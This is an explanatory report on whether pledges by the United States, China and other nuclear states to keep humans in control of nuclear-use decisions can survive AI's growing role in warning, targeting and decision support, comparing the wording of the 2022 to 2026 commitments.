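# Whether restraint on AI in nuclear command and control can hold as surveillance, missile guidance and targeting improve

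## How a nuclear launch is decided and where AI can enter

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. The American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The forces must always be able to carry out a genuine presidential order, and no weapon may ever go off without one. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls these competing demands the "always/never" requirement.

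Computers have been used in this work since the 1950s, when the US air-defence system SAGE ran on one of the first computer networks. Today's software can do far more, and governments have begun to state a limit. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 a US official reported a wider understanding about AI in major military operations. Judging whether such a limit can last requires knowing which part of the process it covers. The United States is the best example because former commanders and officials have described its procedures in some detail.

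### What "AI" means in this setting

The term "AI" covers technologies with quite different weaknesses. Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert if a heat reading passes a certain threshold. The same input always gives the same output, so testers can check it thoroughly. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that security planners have historically favoured predictable systems like these, and that missile-warning systems already use rule-based AI to identify launches, with human operators validating the result.

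In machine learning, developers train a program on examples, such as many thousands of labelled images, and it then classifies new ones, with some errors. Deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, has brought most of the recent progress in recognising objects in pictures and detecting faint signals in noise. These programs do worst on situations unlike their training data, which is a problem for nuclear command and control because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state.

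Large language models, which are trained on text, can summarise dozens of intelligence reports or draft a list of possible responses. Developers also build them into agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, judged the models of 2025 too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions (Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Models have become much more capable since then. Their opacity is a more persistent problem than their brittleness, because an officer with only four minutes cannot work out how a model arrived at its summary.

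### From the first sensor to the launch

The times below for an American response to incoming Russian land-based missiles come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who became a persistent critic of US alert policy. The schedule is his own reconstruction and assumes that everything works.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
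|---|---|
| 1 | US satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
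| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his identity; the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |
| 50–60 | US missile warheads reach Russia |

Infrared satellites detect a launch first and pass their data to ground stations, which forward it to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command; Strategic Command in Omaha, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars at five sites, from Greenland to California, pick up the missiles later. The US uses both satellites and radars because they rely on different physical principles, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other (Knight-Boyle, *All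 the King's Weapons*, 2025). AI could filter the raw sensor data at this point, separating a rocket plume from atmospheric effects or from a signal that an intruder has planted.

Next the warning teams have to decide what they are looking at. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), software already raises alerts automatically when readings cross preset thresholds, and a US alert requires detections from at least two independent kinds of sensor. Blair's schedule is hard to reconcile with that rule, since it has the president on the line before the radars have detected anything. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, also thinks that the infrared satellites alone might provide enough evidence to wake a president. So the radars may confirm the warning only after the president has begun deliberating. A machine-learning classifier could match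 the plume and trajectory to known missile types, distinguish warheads from decoys and attach a probability to the result. Hays argues that if it worked well, clearer warning would leave more time for more people to confer.

Officers normally bring more and more senior people into the conference until they reach the president, but in a massive surprise attack they would go to the president almost at once. The head of Strategic Command sets out the options and their consequences, which in Blair's account means mainly civilian deaths in Russia. Other advisers may miss the call, as Blair reports has happened in exercises and in real events. The president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. AI can provide decision support here through a merged picture of the battlefield, simulations of what might follow, or a written summary from a language model. Shanahan worries particularly about text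 from intelligence offices outside NC3 that reaches the president's advisers with no sign that a machine helped to write it.

Planners prepare most of the options long in advance. They choose targets and match weapons to them, following guidance that each president issues or inherits, and lawyers review the plans. A military aide carries the options in a briefcase, the "football", in a version so simple that a former aide compared it to a breakfast menu at Denny's. The president may also wait or ask for a new option. Knight-Boyle interviewed people who had done this work and found that Strategic Command can prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time to plan a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives.

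AI could loosen that constraint by drafting and re-ranking options as the other side's forces move. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the National Security Council, gave examples on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*. A model might identify targets that do not matter for the president's political aim, or that other weapons have already destroyed. The president would still choose, but software would have influenced which options were on the list and how they were ranked.

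The president proves his identity by reading a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". The code does not itself launch anything. AI can add little here beyond flagging anomalies, but it gives adversaries a new way to fake audio and video of leaders, which Shanahan lists among the ways an opponent could distort judgement in a crisis.

The Pentagon command center can then turn the order into a message in roughly a minute. The message is about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. It travels by several routes at once, including satellites, relay aircraft and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater to reach submerged submarines. Saltini and colleagues regard message routing as an obvious job for AI, because under attack or jamming the network must find working paths faster than a human operator could.

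People still carry out the launch order. Missile crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch, so a launch could go ahead even if three crews refused. These missiles can launch about two minutes after the crews receive the order. Submarines need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to an estimate from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, but bombers can turn back.

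A machine that released weapons by itself would replace these crews, the president, or both. It would also remove the delay created by the electronic locks on most US warheads. Hays points out that engineers designed these locks to slow the final step and leave room for human oversight.

Estimates vary on how much time the president would have to decide. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) cites analysts who put it at under ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because they make different assumptions about how long it takes to confirm that an attack is real. All of them are for missiles launched from Russian territory, which would take about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine near the US coast might take half as long, and on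 Blair's schedule it would land before the president had given any order.

### Russia, China and the limits of public knowledge

Russia's system, like the American one, is large and decades old, with hundreds of components under a single decision-maker. It also includes Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet-era system meant to send a retaliatory order if an attack kills the leadership. Outsiders still argue about how automatic Perimeter is. China's system is simpler and has less Cold War equipment to work around, which Saltini and colleagues think lets China adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan leave the launch decision to councils chaired by their prime ministers.

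The evidence for all of this is thin. Even in the American case, the Pentagon keeps its rules for certifying NC3 equipment secret, and Saltini and colleagues had to infer many uses of AI from official statements and contractors' descriptions. Vaddi calls the way each country is bringing AI into its military "a well-kept secret".

### In the loop, on the loop, out of it

People discussing human control usually use terms such as "human in the loop," and usually trace them to the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive covers weapons in general and does not use these terms, but its definitions correspond closely to them.

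- **Human in the loop** matches the department's "semi-autonomous" weapon, which should engage only targets "selected by a human operator".
- **Human on the loop** matches its "human-supervised autonomous" weapon. The machine selects and attacks targets by itself, while operators have "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements".
- **Full automation** means that a weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", and that no person is watching with the power to stop it. The department's own term, "autonomous", covers supervised weapons as well.

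CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel who mistakenly believed in 2021 that the directive obliged him to keep a human in the decision. The directive requires only that designers allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DefenseScoop reported that a 2023 revision left the definition of an autonomous weapon nearly unchanged.

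The vocabulary fits a gun or a drone better than a nuclear launch, which involves people at many points: the warning officer, the commander who briefs, the president and the crew. A state could keep a human in the loop at one of these points and automate the others. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements from seven nuclear-armed states in favour of human control, and finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations. Vaddi describes a case that would be hard to classify under any definition. A president approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the individual launchers without further approval. A single human decision would cover perhaps a hundred attacks. The United States has no nuclear delivery system that works this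 way, and Vaddi was looking some 30 years ahead.

### Why the final decision is only part of the matter

Nuclear deterrence between large powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. A state with this capability gains little from striking first and can wait. States protect it by hiding some of their weapons on submarines or on mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire missiles and move around to avoid being destroyed.

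Counterforce is the attempt to take that ability away by attacking an adversary's nuclear weapons and command system rather than its cities. It depends on information. In Vaddi's example, US planners want to destroy a mobile launcher somewhere in a forest, but their intelligence is slightly out of date, so they might have to use two or three nuclear weapons. With a fresher location, one weapon might be enough, possibly a conventional one already circling nearby.

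A state that fears counterforce can adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects missiles in silos, whose positions everybody knows, but it means acting on a report that may be wrong. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this "launch under attack", a phrase that Hays uses only for firing after the first explosions.) In the long-running argument over the policy, the physicist Richard Garwin thought it would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post* (National Security Archive, 2019). The United States keeps the option without committing itself to it. A president could also hold back and rely on the submarines. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the present arrangement consider that choice a sufficient safeguard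 against haste.

That safeguard depends on the president's confidence that the submarines will survive, which a promise about who decides does not protect. Chris McGuire, who worked on the American pledge at the White House, said on the same podcast that people who take it to mean "no AI in NC3" are badly mistaken. He said the pledge concerns the decision to use the weapons, and he expects AI to be very useful in early warning. ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), missile guidance and conventional targeting are even further removed from the president's decision, and states can use AI to improve all of them without breaking their pledges. But Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably locate mobile launchers or submarines, the side being watched would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the incentive to strike first would grow.

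Better sensors could also give a leader more time by exposing a false warning sooner. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that automated capabilities could instead push leaders to react faster and so make errors more likely. Every nuclear-armed state could keep a human in charge of the final decision, as promised, and technology could still change how many minutes that person has and how much he stands to lose by waiting.

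## What the United States, China and other nuclear states have promised

Since 2022 the nuclear-armed states have made about a dozen promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The wording varies, and because a launch involves many people, from the warning officer to the missile crew, a few words can change which stages of the process a promise covers.

### Lima, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and each government then published its own summary of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

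The sentence does not mention AI. It is connected to the subject only by its place in a paragraph about AI, between a sentence on AI safety and another urging care in developing military AI. Read alone, it would also rule out a launch by a simple timer or by the kind of rule-based trigger that engineers could have built in the 1970s. The verb "maintain" implies that both countries already had human control, so neither had to change anything. The sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, which in Bruce Blair's schedule for an American response consists of about seven minutes of presidential deliberation and the order itself.

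The Arms Control Association traces the idea to a US commission on AI and national security, which recommended in 2021 that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The commission also wanted Washington to discuss AI and crisis stability separately with Russia and China. The United States achieved roughly the first of these aims at Lima, but only with China.

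The Chinese government gave two accounts of the meeting. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the official readouts together, and the sentence on nuclear weapons is nearly identical in both, though the presidents "stressed" the need in the Chinese version and "affirmed" it in the American one. The Chinese readout omits the American sentence on military AI and the words about addressing the risks of AI systems. A spokesperson then listed both points among the meeting's "common understandings" in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, so their omission from the readout did not mean that Beijing disagreed.

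Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the agreement's purpose to reporters the same day, in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about a longer-term danger, that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces". He said that you have to start somewhere, and that human control over the decision was a straightforward proposition to start with. He described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them.

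On Sullivan's account, the content of the sentence mattered less than Washington and Beijing's agreement on one, which they had been unable to reach a year earlier at their summit in Woodside, California. If neither government intended to let a machine decide, both can keep the promise for years without giving anything up, and observers could infer little from their compliance about how they would behave if automation began to look useful.

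### The broader wording, and China's refusal

Two months before Lima, governments met in Seoul for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its closing document, the "Blueprint for Action", calls for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not.

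A reporter in Lima who asked Sullivan about this refusal overstated the Seoul document by describing it as a deal for no AI use in nuclear launches. The blueprint would let a state use AI at any stage, provided that people keep control of the critical actions. It still reaches much further than the Lima statement, which leaves out both "informing" and "executing" a nuclear decision. "Informing" includes the satellites and radars, the warning teams who judge their readings, and the general who briefs the president. "Executing" includes the message to the forces and the crews who unlock and fire the missiles.

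The reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, but Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese. China may have objected to the blueprint's scope, being willing to promise a human decision but not human control over warning and advice. But the blueprint dealt with military AI in general, so China's objections may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. China had also acknowledged the wider dangers. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper that lists "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI. The safest conclusion is that in 2024 the two governments could agree on the narrow sentence but not on the broad one.

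The United States, Britain and France used the broad wording before the Seoul summit, in an August 2022 joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons and recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear powers. Two months later the Biden administration adopted a version as national policy in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of what the weapons are for. The administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

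The Trump administration kept the policy. In May 2026 it reported to the next review conference that the United States would retain a human in the loop, "in all cases", for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or stop nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, which seems right, but the wording changed. The 2022 policy required a human for every critical action. The 2026 report drops the phrase about critical actions and requires a human for informing and executing. This could be stricter, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical. It could also be looser, because informing a president involves hundreds of actions and having one officer involved in any of them might be enough to satisfy the wording. The quoted sentence doesn't make clear which reading the administration intends.

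Both American versions also cover the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the Lima statement does not. The difference would matter if a system were already carrying out a series of strikes and the president wanted to end them.

Congress addressed part of this in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, one of the annual laws that set US defence policy. The section declares that AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons must require "positive human actions". This assumes that the president decides, and it covers the steps that follow. "Positive" means that somebody has to act for the launch to go ahead, so a system that fired unless an officer stopped it would conflict with the principle, even though a human was on the loop. But "should not compromise" declares a policy, which is weaker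 than a flat prohibition on building such a system.

The United States has promised more in its own law and policy than in its Lima joint statement with China. The joint statement covers human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, section 1638 covers carrying out that decision, and the 2022 and 2026 policy documents add the information the president relies on. China has accepted only the first of these commitments. It could therefore keep its promise and still automate parts of its warning system, while the United States has promised to keep the same parts of its own system under human control.

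### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi's next statements on the subject were broader and vaguer. He held talks with Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) contains the line "AI must be kept under human control." The ministry includes it among Xi's own remarks and does not present it as an agreement between the two presidents. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) gives a slightly different English version, a proposal to Trump that "the two sides should maintain human control over AI technologies", but does not report his answer.

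The September line resembles the Lima statement, as Lonergan notes, but the two cover different things. The Lima sentence applies to one decision, whatever technology is used to make it. The September line is about AI in any use, including a hospital's diagnostic software as well as a missile-warning computer, and doesn't mention nuclear weapons or armed forces. Lonergan also points out that Beijing thinks about AI risk partly in terms of the security of the Communist Party and its rule, so "human control" may have a domestic meaning for Xi that has little to do with launch procedures.

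Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, back from the meeting, told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him at some length. He used the initials SI, for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In the course of the interview he described the agreement in three ways:

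- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first commitment applies to any military decision, large or small, but under it the machine makes the decision and people need only be "involved", which is a weaker word than "control". An officer who receives a copy of the order is involved in some sense. The second limits what the machine may do, and its meaning depends on the word "autonomous". The Pentagon applies that word to supervised weapons too, so by its definition the second commitment would forbid a human-on-the-loop arrangement for major actions. Many people would not call a supervised system autonomous, and by their definition the arrangement would be allowed.

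The third version concerns the start of an operation. Vaddi imagines autonomous weapons hunting launchers under a plan the president has approved. This would easily satisfy the third version, because a human launched the operation, but it might well violate the second.

The word "major" is also ambiguous. A nuclear strike presumably counts, but a single conventional drone attack on a mobile launcher might not seem major to the attacker, while the launcher's owner could see it as the start of a counterforce campaign. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

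China's published accounts do not record the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", repeating the September line, again as his own remark. The fuller Chinese-language account by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. In the part on what both sides agreed, they undertake to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability" in their relations, with no mention of military decisions.

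The American wording in circulation is Bessent's. The White House released its fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on the day of his interview. It is unclear whether the two governments agreed on a written text about military AI.

Bessent was well placed to know what had happened in Shenzhen. He had negotiated with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, over AI in September, and he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. China's silence does not mean he was wrong, since its first readout from Lima omitted a point that its spokesperson confirmed soon afterwards. But in 2024 both governments published the central sentence of the Lima agreement in almost the same words within a day or so. For Shenzhen, there is only a spoken description from Washington, in three versions, and a more general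 remark from Beijing. Bessent may have been accurately describing a private exchange, or he may have been generously interpreting what Xi usually says about AI. Until Beijing confirms the military part, Lima remains the firmer commitment, although the Shenzhen agreement would be wider if both sides meant it.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way summit in Shenzhen that day and issued a declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, limits on international courts, and nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. The declaration would have been a natural place to bring Russia into the understanding between Biden and Xi, and the promised dialogue might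 still do that. For now, Russia is not a party to the Lima statement or the other Shenzhen statement.

### What the other nuclear states have said

In December 2024, responding to a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, Russia called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and placed responsibility for using force on the human decision-maker. It also opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. That objection is fair, but leaving the terms out lets each state decide for itself what control consists of.

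On nuclear weapons in particular, Russia told the 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. A decisive role is not an exclusive one. Even Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" system, might be compatible with this wording if a leader has to switch it on beforehand. The quoted statement does not address the case. (Both Russian texts are known in English from unofficial machine translations, so the exact choice of words deserves some caution.)

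Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The British government was openly keeping the option of putting AI into those systems. Two months later it signed the joint paper with the United States and France, which goes further by also covering how decisions are informed. Political control could survive even if machines supplied most of the information. France relies on the joint paper in its report to the 2026 conference, referring back to it under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them.

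China elaborated its position in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, which says that people must bear final responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems" must stay under human control, so that none acts without authorisation. This wording seems to address the serious danger of a weapon acting without orders, but not that of a president giving an authorised order because of a false warning. The white paper also does not define "relevant".

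India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This wording is broader than Lima's in one respect, since decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include putting them on alert or moving them out of storage, as well as firing them. Pakistan, in its response to the UN resolution, supported "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. Russia wants to keep the term "meaningful human control" out of agreements. Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which commits it, at least politically, to more than India has promised. The Arms Control Association's list of seven states does not include Israel or North Korea.

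### A program that only ranks threats

Suppose a program reads satellite data, radar tracks and intelligence reports, and gives the president a list of threats ranked by urgency. One night it lists a suspected missile launch first, a submarine that left port unexpectedly second, and an intrusion into a communications network third. The ranking influences what the president hears about first, and so what he asks about in the few minutes he has, even though the program recommends nothing and cannot transmit an order.

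| Text | Where people must have a role | Does it cover the ranking program? |
|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of the weapons | No; it leaves room for AI in strategic systems |
| US-UK-French paper, August 2022, and Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Critical actions that inform or execute a decision | Yes, if the ranking is "critical" |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
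| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant" weapons systems | Probably not, since the program is not a weapon |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Only if a ranking counts as a decision |
| US report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| Russian report, 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field | Loosely; human judgment must prevail over the ranking |
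| Xi's remarks, September and November 2026 | All AI | Yes, but with no test of what control means |
| Shenzhen, in Bessent's description | Military decisions by AI; major military actions | Only if a ranking counts as a decision |

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is easy to keep because it covers only the final decision. A president who makes that decision still meets it, even if an AI program has mistaken a flock of birds for the most serious threat.

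The 2022 wording is harder to apply. It covers the program, because the ranking plainly informs a decision and a government would struggle to argue that it is not critical when the president has only minutes to think. But the wording does not specify what the human must do. An officer might check every entry against the raw data before the president sees the list, or simply read the list aloud, with the right to object. Or engineers might have approved the ranking method two years earlier, with nobody reviewing its results when the list is produced. A government could call any of these "human control and involvement", but only the first offers much protection against a bad ranking. The phrase "human in the loop" does not help, because the Pentagon definition behind it concerns a person who selects and authorises targets, and nobody has defined the phrase for summaries.

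Of the seven states, only the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan have endorsed language that clearly covers software of this kind, and even they have not said publicly what that language requires. Xi's remarks are broad enough to include such software, but they apply equally to every AI system and so give an officer in a command centre no guidance on what to do with this one.

### What the promises amount to in law

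None of the international promises is a treaty. After the Lima meeting, the two governments published separate accounts and signed no document with obligations that either could invoke against the other. The 2022 paper and the 2026 national reports are policy declarations by the states that submitted them. The Seoul blueprint is not binding, even on those who endorsed it. Under international law, a state can sometimes bind itself by a public declaration, but only if it clearly intends to, and phrases like "affirmed the need" suggest no such intention.

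Congress enacted Section 1638, so a president cannot repeal it alone, though Congress could change it in any later year. The section creates no obligation towards China or Russia, and the sentence quoted above declares a policy without setting a penalty for departing from it.

The missing definitions matter as much as the missing signatures. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. The name of the technology is also unsettled. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence",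 but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same dialogue as one on "artificial intelligence". This is harmless for most purposes, but in a rule about what a machine may not do, it leaves unclear whether older, rule-based automation counts. Lima avoids that problem by not naming a technology.

The Trump administration has also made clear that it does not want the talks to produce binding rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position leaves room for a bilateral understanding on nuclear weapons, but it makes a treaty with inspectors less likely while the administration is in office.

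Informal promises can still last. Asked in Lima whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not." Eighteen months later that administration told the review conference, in language close to Biden's, that it was keeping a human in the loop. This agreement between two governments that disagreed about a great deal is some evidence that support for the principle in Washington does not depend on one president's diplomacy. The principle has not yet been tested by pressure from military planners for an exception. If a president granted one, the Lima statement would not require the United States to give notice or follow a withdrawal procedure, and China might not find out because the statement provides for no inspections.

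## Four views on whether the restraint will hold

People who forecast whether these promises will hold often have different promises in mind. A forecaster can reasonably expect the narrow Lima promise to survive and the wider 2022 promise to fail. Few of the authors below fit entirely within one of the four views, and some have written strong arguments for two.

### It will hold

On the optimistic view, governments lose little by keeping the promise not to hand the launch decision to a machine, because none of them wants to do it. A leader whose country has a secure second-strike capability would gain almost nothing from it. That leader would also be giving up the most serious decision in government and trusting that the software contains no fatal error. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted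 AI to control nuclear weapons.

Armed forces also change slowly. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that reducing risk depends less on how fast AI develops than on how fast militaries can absorb it. A military gains an advantage from a new technology by building it into training, doctrine and routine, which takes much longer than buying it. Agreements reached now would therefore govern capabilities that stay in flux "for years rather than months". Nuclear commands are probably slower than most. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought risk-averse bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning for nuclear operations and expected a strong organisational bias towards human control.

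Shanahan adds that automating launch authority is a well-understood danger and "relatively easy to proscribe". In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures.

None of these authors is as confident as the argument built from their work suggests. Sullivan's account of Lima shows that even an easy promise was hard to obtain. He told PBS that the agreement was "relatively low hanging fruit" and still took nearly a year to negotiate; in his 2026 article he says it took more than a year. He explains that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a separate deal with Washington would have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. On the day of the agreement he told reporters that he was not predicting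 any further steps, according to the White House transcript. If a promise that required neither side to give anything up took about a year, one that required a military sacrifice would presumably take much longer.

Sullivan also worries about risks the Lima promise does not cover. He expects AI to shorten the time for military decisions, and he thinks an AI-powered system could start or escalate a conflict by accident. Shanahan thinks that without agreements or established norms, a state will become more likely to put AI directly into nuclear command. He thinks its indirect influence, through intelligence and conventional systems, is almost certain. He also points to an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In its original draft, the State Department asked governments to keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the published version does not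 mention nuclear weapons.

Perry World House notes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that could launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Its paper introduces a project to find agreements that Washington and Beijing might accept. The paper is better evidence that such agreements are possible than that they will last. It describes a poor diplomatic background, in which New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without a consensus document.

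The weakest premise may be that no leader wants to surrender the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it assumes that leaders trust their own officers. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. A leader who did this would be using automation to keep personal control, so his reluctance to surrender the decision would not restrain him.

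### It will hold in words and lose its substance

A government could keep its promise as worded while AI took over most of the judgement behind the order. As with the threat-ranking program, the software would run before the president decided, and he would have no independent way to check it.

Herbert Lin of Stanford University (2025) describes the extreme case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He imagines a chain of command with no people between the satellites and radars and the national leader, who receives a high-confidence recommendation from an AI. This would technically keep a human in the loop, but Lin finds it "hardly reassuring" because the leader would know only what the AI had supplied. He supports many other uses of AI in nuclear forces.

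Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan (2024) turned this worry into a criticism of the Lima statement three weeks after the presidents made it. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, they argue that ruling out a machine that seizes control of the weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch. An AI system may invent threat data, its reasoning may be impossible to inspect, and an adversary may tamper with it. Leaving a person at the end of the process fixes none of these faults, and it adds the risk that the person will trust the system too much, or distrust it and hesitate when speed is critical.

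Saltini and Pan also think the promise to keep humans in the loop can do harm by giving governments a false sense of security. A state can comply by pointing to the officer in the loop, without asking how likely the whole system is to fail. They would rather have governments agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in ten million per year, and then show that their mix of people and machines stays below it. A human check would then count only for the errors it could be expected to catch. Without such a limit, they conclude, these promises offer "little more than an illusion of safety". They concede that much of the discussion about AI's effects is speculative, because the models keep changing and the nuclear systems are secret, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence.

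The Arms Control Association makes a milder version of the argument. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. One of his concerns is that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions a person might have thought of. This error is hard to catch because even a careful president can question every option on a list without noticing that a better one is missing.

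Kimball would keep the principle and add a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states, preferably binding, and technical "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. He also wants these states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time whatever software they use.

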